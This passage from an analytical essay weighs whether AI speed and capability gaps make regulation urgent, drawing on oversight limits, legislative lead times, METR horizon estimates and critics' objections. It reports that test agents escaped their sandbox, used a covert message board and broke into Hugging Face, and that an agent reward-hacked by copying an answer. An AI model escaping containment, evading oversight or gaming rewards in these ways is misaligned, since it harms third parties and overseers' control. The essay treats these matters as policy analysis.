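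If the agents had worked ten times more slowly, Hugging Face would have had days instead of hours to respond, but OpenAI's staff would presumably have made the same decision on 27 June. If the staff had stopped the test that day and found out what the message board was for, the speed of the July attack might never have mattered. Even that is uncertain, because the agents had rebuilt the earlier board so quickly.

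The incident also had a cause unrelated to speed or slow supervisors. In some training runs, agents received a positive reward even when they used forbidden shortcuts, which teaches a model to use them again. Axios reports that one agent got full credit for copying the answer from a program it was supposed to recreate. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (training a model to do what its developers intend) as of security.

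The UN panel, as quoted by Torreggiani and colleagues, called the incident one of "the clearest real-world warnings yet" that people could lose control of AI. It also concluded that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people can keep control of more capable systems. That is fair, because a late success against one group of agents is little evidence that people could stop better ones. But the incident does not prove that oversight is impossible. People and ordinary monitoring tools noticed the warning signs weeks ahead, and a company that had taken them more seriously would have had time to act.

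### Limits set in advance

The main objection to premise 4 is that people don't have to act as fast as an AI to oversee it. They can take their time writing a rule and have a computer enforce it, as stock exchanges do when they halt trading automatically after a steep fall.

In the example of the 50 agents, suppose that 40 of the 1,000 actions each hour are payments to accounts the company has never paid before, and that only these could do serious harm. The company can program its payment system to hold them until someone approves. One reviewer, who would otherwise have missed a single bad payment 95% of the time, can check all 40 in 40 minutes while the agents carry on with the other 960 actions at full speed.

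The second part of the objection is that checking is often easier than doing. Finding the combination of a safe may take days, but anyone can check it by trying the door. Testing the Bun port or checking a Lean proof is likewise easier than writing it. Reid and colleagues regard software as something of an exception, though, because programs can test programs and errors tend to surface quickly. Legal advice needs a qualified lawyer to check it. A long-term plan has no correct answer to compare it with, and early mistakes affect every later step.

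Both parts of the objection work well for actions that people can undo. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending machine in an office. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and had lost money by the end of the month. Nobody needed to intervene within seconds. A rule against selling below cost would have stopped the cube sales, and a weekly check of the accounts would have caught the discounts while the losses were still small.

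Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that people control an irreversible decision only if they can prevent or constrain it beforehand. Watching the action or reviewing it afterwards doesn't help once it has happened. Hugging Face could cancel the stolen credentials within days, but the agents had also downloaded four private collections of code, and the company could not undo the copying.

The remaining options are approval and limits, but a limit protects only against actions that someone anticipated. Mitchell and colleagues note that nobody can list everything an agent might do, since people use agents to avoid giving step-by-step instructions. Agents can also break the limits they are given. OpenAI cut its agents off from the internet and from one another in advance, and the agents got past both restrictions. So fixed limits reduce the need for fast human reactions, but someone still needs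 to respond when an agent breaks one.

Most actions fall between these extremes because people can undo them for a limited time. If a bank lets the company recall a payment within 24 hours, a thorough daily review is enough, however quickly the agent made the payment. Speed still matters because the 50 agents take 24,000 actions in those 24 hours, and later actions build on earlier ones. If an agent orders the wrong goods in the morning and other agents have sold them to customers by the afternoon, cancelling the order no longer fixes the mistake.

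Companies can often give themselves more time to intervene. They can keep backups that agents cannot delete, delay large payments by a day, or let agents work on a copy of a database and check the changes before applying them. Each measure makes an otherwise irreversible action reversible, though it usually slows the work somewhat. Such measures are easy to arrange for files and money, but much harder for a published secret or a dose of medicine.

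Companies can also use AI systems to monitor other AI systems, which solves the problem of speed because a monitor can read as fast as the agents write. But the monitor may share the agents' faults, since models tend to make the same mistakes. When Anthropic repeated its vending experiment with better models and oversight tools, including a second agent as "CEO", results improved substantially in its own offices. At *The Wall Street Journal*, however, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. A monitor that differs from the agents it watches, and that people test with planted errors, should do better than a copy of those agents. A person still has to decide what to do when the monitor raises an alarm, as the staff on call did on 27 June.

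Premise 4 is therefore too broad. People can't approve or follow every action of a large group of fast agents, but they can oversee them where they know in advance which actions are dangerous, or can undo the damage in time. The premise is most convincing for irreversible actions that nobody foresaw. The critics' examples of well-supervised machines do little to weaken it there, because machines such as printing presses don't try to get around their operators.

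## When a gap in capability makes regulation urgent

Even if people can't fully oversee large groups of fast agents, legislators might still have time to study the problem before they act. Premise 6 is that they don't, because rules take longer to prepare than the danger takes to arrive. To test this premise, legislators need to estimate both times and what they would lose by acting on too little evidence.

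### The price of a year's delay

Suppose a government is considering a rule that would take 24 months to go from first draft to becoming binding. Officials think the danger it addresses has a 25% chance of beginning in 12 months, a 50% chance of beginning in 30 months and a 25% chance of beginning in 60 months.

If they start now, the rule takes effect in month 24. It is 12 months late in the first case and on time in the other two, so the expected time without protection is a quarter of 12 months, or 3 months. If they start in a year, the rule takes effect in month 36. It is then 24 months late in the first case and 6 months late in the second, and the expected time without protection is

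0.25 × 24 + 0.5 × 6 = 9 months

So a year's delay adds 6 expected months of exposure. To decide whether to wait, the officials also need to know what they would gain from the year. Companies would save a year of compliance costs, and the officials could write a better rule if new evidence showed that their first idea was wrong. Starting now is the better choice if

6h > 12c + pL

Here h is the harm the rule would prevent in each month of danger, and c is its monthly cost to companies. p is the chance that a year of evidence would improve the rule, and L is the loss from having the worse version.

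If h is €100 million and c is €20 million, delay causes €600 million in harm and saves €240 million in compliance costs, a net loss of €360 million. If p is 30%, delay becomes the better choice once L exceeds €1.2 billion. A rule that kept a useful medical system off the market for years might cost that much, but a duty to report accidents almost certainly wouldn't.

Officials who start now can also keep learning while they draft. If they can still rewrite the rule a year into the process, they can use most of the evidence they would have waited for, and p is small. The case for waiting is much stronger when starting early would also mean settling the details early.

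Counting months works for harm that builds up over time, such as fraud. For a single irreversible disaster that could happen as soon as the danger begins, the officials should ask how likely the danger is to begin before the rule is in place. A year's delay raises that chance from 25% to 75%. If the disaster is bad enough, this increase outweighs almost any harm from a premature rule. But supporters could use the same reasoning to justify almost any rule by imagining a large enough disaster, so they need evidence that the disaster is likely enough to matter.

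### Why a bigger gap isn't always more urgent

The formula does not include how far AI outperforms people. A wider gap makes regulation more urgent only if it increases the harm or makes it happen sooner. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades and keep improving, but nobody needs protection from them because losing at chess does no harm. A model only slightly better than human experts at finding weaknesses in hospital software could be an urgent problem if hospitals needed years to replace that software.

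How urgent it is to regulate the same AI depends on how long a rule takes to put in place. If the rule took 6 months instead of 24, starting now would leave no expected months unprotected, and starting in a year would leave 1.5. Waiting a year would then add 1.5 expected unprotected months instead of 6. A government can therefore wait longer for evidence if it can legislate quickly or knows the danger is still many years off.

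### Seven years for the EU's AI Act

Real laws can take much longer than 24 months. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and some of its main duties won't apply until 2028.

| Step | Date | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The Act enters into force | August 2024 | 40 |
| The first bans apply | February 2025 | 46 |
| Enforcement against general-purpose models begins | August 2026 | 64 |
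| The first high-risk duties apply | December 2027 | 80 |
| The remaining high-risk duties apply | August 2028 | 88 |

High-risk systems include those that employers use to choose job applicants. Shrivastava notes in *Speed to safety* that the duties for these systems were originally due on 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the amendment postponing those duties took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

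With a lead time of 64 months, the invented rule would be late in all three cases. Even if the government started at once, it could expect 31 months without protection, and each month of delay would add another. It would need some quicker protection in the meantime, whatever it decided about the law.

California's bill on transparency for frontier developers became binding law in about a year. But in the US Congress, several bills and drafts were circulating in December 2026 without a clear consensus on what a final law should contain, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). The September accord between President Trump and the heads of large technology companies is voluntary, so it has not shortened the wait for a binding federal rule.

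### How long a task can AI complete?

People who argue about when AI will become seriously dangerous often cite METR's time horizons, because nobody can measure that date. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do each one. It then has a model attempt the tasks and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, so a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

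METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a time horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a time horizon of about 12 hours.

A model that fails half the time is too unreliable for most jobs, so METR also publishes horizons for 80% success, which are far shorter. Before the correction, METR gave Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours and an 80% horizon of about one hour. This helps to explain why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gave a figure of only half an hour for tasks that agents could do reliably.

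The 50% horizon still matters for people who can tolerate failed attempts, as the GTG-1002 attackers could. With four independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, at least one succeeds 94% of the time, so a model can be useful to criminals well before a careful business would rely on it.

METR distrusts estimates above 16 hours because its tests contain too few tasks that long. If a model completes nearly every task, its horizon might be 20 hours or 100, and the estimate depends on a few results and the assumed shape of the curve. METR therefore lists Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026, at at least 16 hours and gives no upper figure. By August, Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself* could report only that Anthropic's latest systems completed tasks that would take a person more than a working day.

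Published estimates of the horizon's doubling time also vary. METR found about 7 months for 2019 to 2025, but 89 days when it used only models released since 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives roughly 4 months, and the forum post *METR Time Horizons* gives 3.5 months. The table shows what each rate would mean for a 24-month rule begun in February 2026, when the horizon was about 12 hours.

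| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon when the rule takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | about 3 working weeks |
| 4 months | 8 times | about 19 working weeks |
| 3.5 months | 11 times | about 35 working weeks |
| 89 days | 17 times | almost 90 working weeks |

The fastest estimate gives a horizon 27 times as long as the slowest, so these estimates can't be used to predict the year of a disaster. They also come mainly from coding tasks, on which AI companies work especially hard to improve performance. Even the slowest rate implies that models would complete tasks ten times as long by the time the rule took effect, so a rule based on the abilities of existing models would already be out of date.

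There is better evidence that progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares how well different curves, such as a straight line and one that steepens, predict results that were not used to fit them. It finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures, and attributes that acceleration to reasoning models, which write out intermediate working before they answer.

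### AI that does AI research

Progress could speed up further if AI took over AI research. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, with only high-level human supervision, up from about 1% early in the year. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. By Amdahl's law, doing 26% of a job instantly would make the whole job only 1.35 times as fast, though Claude also helps people with much of the rest.

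In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) examine whether AI research could become a runaway process, in which better models do more of the research and produce still better models. They define an intelligence explosion as AI-driven progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. They estimate that once models reach expert level at today's running costs, a single frontier developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers.

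This is the most direct way that AI's present advantages, especially parallel work, could speed up its development. But a million copies may duplicate one another's work or wait for the same experiment. Chan and colleagues also list obstacles such as scarce chips and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and training runs that can take three months or more.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to work out how strong the feedback is now. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up without more people or chips. This happens if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

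1 × x × 6.5 > 1

The first number measures how training efficiency responds to research effort. Training is more efficient when it takes less computation to reach the same capability. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which gives 1. The last number means that a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests. The unknown x is how much each additional point raises research effort, and it would have to be at least 0.15, or about 15%.

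For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. On this estimate, the loop would sustain itself if switching to Opus 4.8 made Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

To see how close the company is, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. Anthropic's engineers reported that a recent model made them four times as productive, while evidence on the earlier one showed no clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point, since 1.09 to the 16th power is roughly 4. That is below 15%, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate.

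METR (2026) found smaller gains in a May survey, in which technical workers typically said that AI tools had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. Over the same 16 points, that would be 2 to 4% per point, so the feedback would have to be roughly 3.5 to 7 times stronger to sustain itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the writer Ramez Naam independently estimates that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger, though he adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same.

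These estimates are compatible with the more alarming ones in Chan and colleagues' paper, which concern a later stage, after AI has taken over all the research. According to an analysis the paper cites, progress would then become ten times faster within about 18 months if the historical returns to research continued and nothing else got in the way. Chan and colleagues agree that AI has not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, but they think newer systems are probably getting close.

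### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most recent evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From August to October, its researchers studied Anthropic's internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

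METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the speedup in Anthropic's progress, and it guesses that AI's help accounts for about 80% of it. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before without that help. People still direct the work and use the models mainly as assistants.

The estimate has several weaknesses. It depends on tests with clear answers, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. In informal polls, employees with access to the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. If the employees were right, and the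 whole company were only twice as fast, most of their individual gains would not be carrying over to the company as a whole.

Anthropic's own estimates have risen too. According to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in September, and a later report on a smaller model put it at about 1.7. The Opus estimate is evidence of faster research, but a one-time gain of that size doesn't mean that each improvement leads to a larger one.

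*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that rapid growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-sustaining loop. A company could grow rapidly just by adding people and chips. It could also have passed the threshold for a self-sustaining loop without any visible sign if each improvement took a long time to feed back into research. Legislators who waited for an unmistakable acceleration might therefore see it only after the process was under way.

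### A doubled pace is enough

A rule can be urgent without an intelligence explosion. Suppose the officials in the invented example based their three dates on the existing pace of development, which then doubles permanently. The danger would begin in 6, 15 or 30 months instead of 12, 30 or 60.

| | Start now | Start in a year | Cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 3 months unprotected | 9 months | 6 months |
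| Doubled pace | 9 months unprotected | 19.5 months | 10.5 months |

At the doubled pace, starting now leaves as much time without protection as starting a year late did at the original pace. If the costs are the same as before, the government should now wait only if the wrong rule would cost more than €2.7 billion. The example would be too pessimistic if the officials' original dates had already allowed for faster progress.

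In Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economist Noah Smith doubts that the explosion is the right thing to argue about. He had written earlier that AI would soon be far beyond people in most respects even without one. His doubt seems right for the timing of rules. A self-sustaining loop of AI improvement would make the problem much worse, but ruling one out would not show that there is plenty of time to regulate.

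### Who calls for urgency, and why

Huxiu's *"AI Godfather" Hinton's Latest Warning* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview Hinton gave on 6 October, describes his "one or two years" as the time left to prepare rules, safety tests and secure ways of containing models. His warning in September that Congress had about a year likewise did not mean that a catastrophe was due in 2027. He worries that models are improving fast and beginning to help build their successors (premise 6).

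If Hinton is right about the window, a law on the EU's timetable would miss it by years. Only an unusually fast law or existing government powers could take effect in time. His deadline is therefore a better argument for quick interim measures than for another long legislative process.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also bases his case on the pace of development. In his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" he called on the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up, and he promised outside evaluators permanent access to his company. Slowing development, like speeding up legislation, would help get a rule in place before the danger arrives. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that he also thinks democracies can slow down only so far because they feel they have to stay ahead of China.

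OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call, while President Trump and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed with it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A leading company has an interest in asking its rivals to slow down. When Anthropic made a similar appeal in June, Mint raised the suspicion of self-interest but judged Anthropic's leaders sincere. METR's finding gives critics more to question, because Anthropic was developing its own models at twice the old pace while Amodei called for restraint.

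Some researchers have emphasised the size of the harm (premise 5). Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Evan Hubinger, who leads tests of Anthropic's safety methods, put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. At that level of risk, even an expensive precaution would be worth taking if it worked. But the estimate is one person's judgement, and there are no past cases to check it against.

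The paper by Chan and colleagues has the most complete argument of the four. Hinton and Bengio are among its authors, along with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They argue that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to build and would come too late if work began only after dangerous capabilities had arrived. They also explain why faster AI wouldn't necessarily speed up defence as much as attacks. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient.

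The people making these calls for regulation all assume that the danger is approaching faster than the protection against it. That assumption is easier to test than a claim about superior intelligence, because anyone can compare how quickly the models and the law are progressing.

Some forecasts leave even less time. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano has called for a pause and thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz sensibly adds that a plan should also work if 2027 passes without a crisis. A law expected to prevent a disaster that year could lose support if nothing happened, even if the danger was only coming later than forecast.

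Public opinion favors regulating quickly. In a September poll, 64% of Americans said that AI was developing too fast, AP reports. This may shorten the lead time for regulation by making legislators more willing to agree, though it isn't evidence of when the danger will arrive.

### Acting before the facts are in

Legislators faced a version of this problem long before AI. David Collingridge described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can still change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, a town could have planned around trams in 1905, but by the time exhaust fumes filled its streets, its shops and houses stood where only drivers could reach them.

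AI may leave less time between the two stages. According to Shrivastava, UN Secretary-General António Guterres has noted that AI reached a billion users in about two years, compared with 15 for the internet. Investment also creates dependence, because investors who have paid for years of growth will resist a rule that slows it. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone agreed to buy up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026.

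Taken alone, the Collingridge dilemma would favour early rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds, in describing the evidence dilemma, that a mistaken rule made early, when governments know least, can also become hard to change. Companies design their products around it, officials build careers on enforcing it, and a parliament may not return to the subject for years.

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT's release, with no separate duties for general-purpose models. Legislators added those duties during negotiations and later postponed the ones for high-risk systems, so starting early didn't lock them into their first ideas. But changing the dates took another law, and companies had spent years preparing for a deadline that moved in the last week before it.

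Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, which means a small L in the formula. A rule that expires unless legislators renew it, or that an agency can adjust within a month, does less harm if it turns out to be wrong. Legislators can therefore accept weaker evidence for it than for a rule that would be nearly impossible to repeal. But companies can also lobby to weaken a flexible rule, and they may put off expensive safety work if they expect the rule to lapse.

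Chan and colleagues suggest preparing measures in advance and activating them as evidence emerges. Slow work, such as training inspectors and agreeing on powers, could then be done before any decision to restrict anyone. This would shorten the lead time in an emergency, provided that somebody can tell when to activate the measures.

That depends on evidence held mostly by the companies. Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR found most informative. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details would help other developers go faster. He may well be right, but a legislature that waits for public evidence can't count on getting it. Unless companies have to report to someone, legislators may learn very little from the year of waiting, in which case p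 in the formula is close to zero.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies publish how long they take to build a system and how long others take to check it. The METR assessment gives a rough idea of both. It lasted 11 weeks, and Anthropic finished training at least one new model in that time, probably two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. But the warning came almost four months after 15 July, and by then Anthropic had newer models.

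## The case that present gaps do not warrant urgency

Many well-informed people followed the events of 2026 and still see no reason to hurry. They reject different premises of the case for urgency, so a reply to one person may not address another's objection.

### Calculators were faster too

ENIAC, an American computer finished in 1945, could do about 5,000 additions a second, which made it 50,000 times faster than someone who needs ten seconds to add two long numbers with a pencil. A model that writes 100 tokens a second is only about 88 times faster than a typist. One DVD can hold the 625 million words that someone might read in a lifetime, and anyone can copy the disc in minutes.

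Critics who raise this objection accept premises 1 to 3 but deny that premise 4 follows from them. They argue that if the size of the gap were a reason to regulate, legislatures should have acted in 1945.

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told Ezra Klein of *The New York Times* that people are starting to forget the multiplication table and that he doesn't think it matters, according to TechRadar's *8 wild quotes from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's latest interview*. He is probably right about arithmetic, since a calculator hardly ever gets a product wrong. The article also raises the question of when people will lose the ability to double-check AI's work, which is a fair worry because AI does make mistakes.

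In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point to fuzzers, which are programs that feed other software masses of odd input until it crashes and reveals a security flaw. Fuzzers have outperformed people at this for years, and anyone can download them. Attackers could use them, but defenders had better access to their own systems and gained more. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the internet's early years were rough, with 15-year-olds bringing down leading shopping sites. Society still got through them without restricting access to computers.

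The usual reply is that AI models are general and can act. A fuzzer finds a flaw and stops, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face used what they found to take private code. This ability is recent. Amodei wrote in September that the models of 2023 could not act "as agents in the world in any coherent way", according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*

The reply is correct, but accepting it means largely giving up the original argument that AI needs rules because it is faster or more knowledgeable than people. For example, a slow agent that controls a hospital's drug pumps needs closer supervision than the fastest calculator.

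Speed matters once a system can act, even if the system is stupid. On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that the firm lost over $460 million. The program had no general intelligence, but it was dangerous because it could spend money faster than the staff could work out what was wrong. The Commission fined the firm under a 2010 rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access, whatever software they use.

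The calculator objection refutes the simple argument that AI needs rules immediately because it is faster, knows more and shares more. Wiener's argument survives the objection because his concern is that a machine can do lasting damage before anyone understands what it is doing.

### Intelligence without power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor set out their wider view that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. By "normal" they don't mean unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too.

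Narayanan and Kapoor deny premise 5, and much of premise 4, by separating intelligence from power. A system that is brilliant at chemistry can poison a river only if it can obtain the chemicals and get them there, and people decide whether it gets the money and access to do so. People can also limit a program to the permissions its task requires, keep logs, and install circuit breakers that cut it off when it behaves oddly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to take up a growing share of people's jobs as AI does more of the work.

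Those who see no urgency also expect ordinary caution to catch many bad systems early. A company will let software order stationery before letting it run a factory. A system that took instructions absurdly literally would fail at ordering stationery, so the company would not trust it with the factory.

Deliberate misuse calls for a different defence, because the harm often depends on context the model doesn't have. The same persuasive email can be marketing or fraud. The GTG-1002 attackers got Claude's help partly by pretending to be security testers. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put more effort into defences that protect the targets, such as email filters, than into making models refuse.

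Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in their essay that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In the fundraising experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI raised about three times as much as professional canvassers. This is weak evidence against the prediction, because the participants were giving away part of a £1 bonus.

The May 2026 essay responds to Derek Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). Thompson accepts that AI's economic effects have been slow so far, but he thinks a technology whose abilities surprise even its developers may justify "extraordinary" measures, such as stopping companies from releasing a model.

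Kapoor and Narayanan call a measure extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens those who wouldn't cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They compare restrictions on AI with the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. That effort took a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and it worked as well as it did because a bomb requires enriched uranium. AI has no such bottleneck, and they estimate that models anyone can use are at most a few months behind the best ones. A government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities scarce would have to restrict open models, then access to commercial ones, and perhaps eventually the movements of researchers.

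People who see no need for urgent regulation prefer resilience, meaning a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Governments could pay experts to attack the computer systems of hospitals and schools and report the weaknesses. They could also screen orders for synthetic biological material, which would make a biological attack harder whether or not the attacker used AI.

This is a strong case against licensing every model, but a weak one against acting quickly. Kapoor and Narayanan write that if restrictions buy only a few months, "the urgent priority should be investing in resilience", but hospitals can't secure their computers in a few months. They also concede that attackers, unlike businesses, don't have to wait for slow organisations to adopt AI, and that the US government has been bad at the patient work of building resilience. They disagree with Hinton more about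 what to do quickly than about whether to act quickly at all.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face two months after the essay appeared. The incident partly supports the essay, because Hugging Face's defenders had to fall back on a freely available model. That is a good reason not to restrict such models carelessly.

But nobody had given the attacking agents power over Hugging Face. They got it during a test, when a cautious company is supposed to find out whether to give a system any power. Testing a system on small tasks first protects people only if its actions stay inside the test environment.

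A law on how companies contain such tests would be fairly ordinary by Kapoor and Narayanan's own criteria. It would respond to harm that has already happened, and its burden would fall on the companies whose agents caused that harm.

### Jet airliners in 1925

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, does not share their fears. In a 2024 post on X, he mocked the urgency of working out how to control superhuman AI by comparing it to someone in 1925 urgently wanting to control aircraft that would carry hundreds of passengers across oceans at nearly the speed of sound. Nobody could have made a jet airliner safe before the jet engine existed, and engineers later did so through decades of refinement. If today's AI likewise lacks the essential parts, premise 6 is false, because the danger is too far off for anyone to prepare usefully.

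His view has hardly changed. In September 2026, Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* quoted him calling large language models "not a viable path" to that goal. He now runs a company, AMI Labs, that is pursuing another approach. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he isn't worried about the rogue agents either. He blames "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the sealed environments in which companies test software, and calls the incidents "totally preventable".

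The fact that the incidents were preventable is a poor argument against rules, because rules can only help with preventable accidents. Better sandboxes also may not be enough. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the outside researchers who studied the break-in think better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

The history of aviation doesn't fully support LeCun's argument. In 1926, a year after the date of his imaginary campaigner's warning, the US Congress passed the Air Commerce Act, which led to pilot licences, aircraft inspections and accident investigations. The Act dealt with the aircraft of the day rather than jets, but it gave the government inspectors and experience long before the first jet airliner entered service in 1952.

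Later results have contradicted some of LeCun's older claims. In January 2022 he said on Lex Fridman's podcast that no model trained only on text, however large, would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly just over a year later.

In 2023 he argued that models which write one token at a time are bound to go wrong in long answers. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays correct is

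(1 − e)^n

If each token had a 0.1% chance of making the answer wrong, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be right 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens about once in 22,000 attempts. The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only if a model can't recover from a mistake. The model instances that converted Bun made thousands of errors over 690 million tokens, then fixed most of them.

LeCun's doubts about how models learn have held up better. Llama 3.1 needed roughly 117,000 times as much text as a child does, and a method that inefficient may well have limits. But a system doesn't have to learn as efficiently as a child to be able to break into a company's computers.

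The psychologist Gary Marcus has a different complaint, that AI is unreliable. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), he argued that the technology behind today's models works best where rough results will do and mistakes matter little. The title has held up poorly, as OpenAI has since released manuscripts that claim to settle 377 open mathematical questions, according to Mint's *Data-centre slowdown*. The same article complains that its author's bank still has no chatbot that can reliably handle a transfer of funds, which is much closer to the unreliability Marcus meant.

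According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and others proposed in February 2026 that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. Suppose an agent completes 90 of 100 tasks. If it always fails the same ten, its owner can give those to a person, but if it fails a different ten each time, someone has to check all hundred.

Sceptics have also usefully checked companies' claims. When Google announced in May 2026 that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues pointed out that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines. Google had not released the prompt or the code. The sceptics still accepted that the experiment added to the evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

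Unreliability is an odd reason to do without rules, because an unreliable AI system can give someone the wrong dose of a medicine even if it never takes over the world. Marcus himself told a US Senate hearing in May 2023 that the government should review AI systems for safety before wide release, somewhat as it reviews medicines.

### Most firms still don't use it

Only 22% of American firms told the Census Bureau in July 2026 that they used AI, up from 18% eight months earlier, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*. Large companies are further along. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year before. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

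People who make this objection deny premise 6 because they think AI can't transform a society that hardly uses it. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says he expects the change to take decades because so much has to go right between a new ability and a useful result. Electricity is the standard precedent. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little, and the big gains came only when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors.

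The economic commentator Martin Wolf, in The Irish Times, cites an International Labour Organization estimate that only 3.3% of the world's jobs are in the group most exposed to generative AI. He calls scepticism about the speed of change justified, but concludes that "Uncertainty justifies readiness, not complacency."

Slow adoption may leave less time than it seems to. If use keeps growing by half a percentage point a month, half of American firms will use AI after another 56 months. If it follows the S-shaped curve typical of new technologies, in which growth speeds up before it levels off, this will take about 40 months. Eight months of data are too few to show which projection is right. But on either one, a law that took 64 months, like the EU's AI Act, would arrive after half of firms were already using AI.

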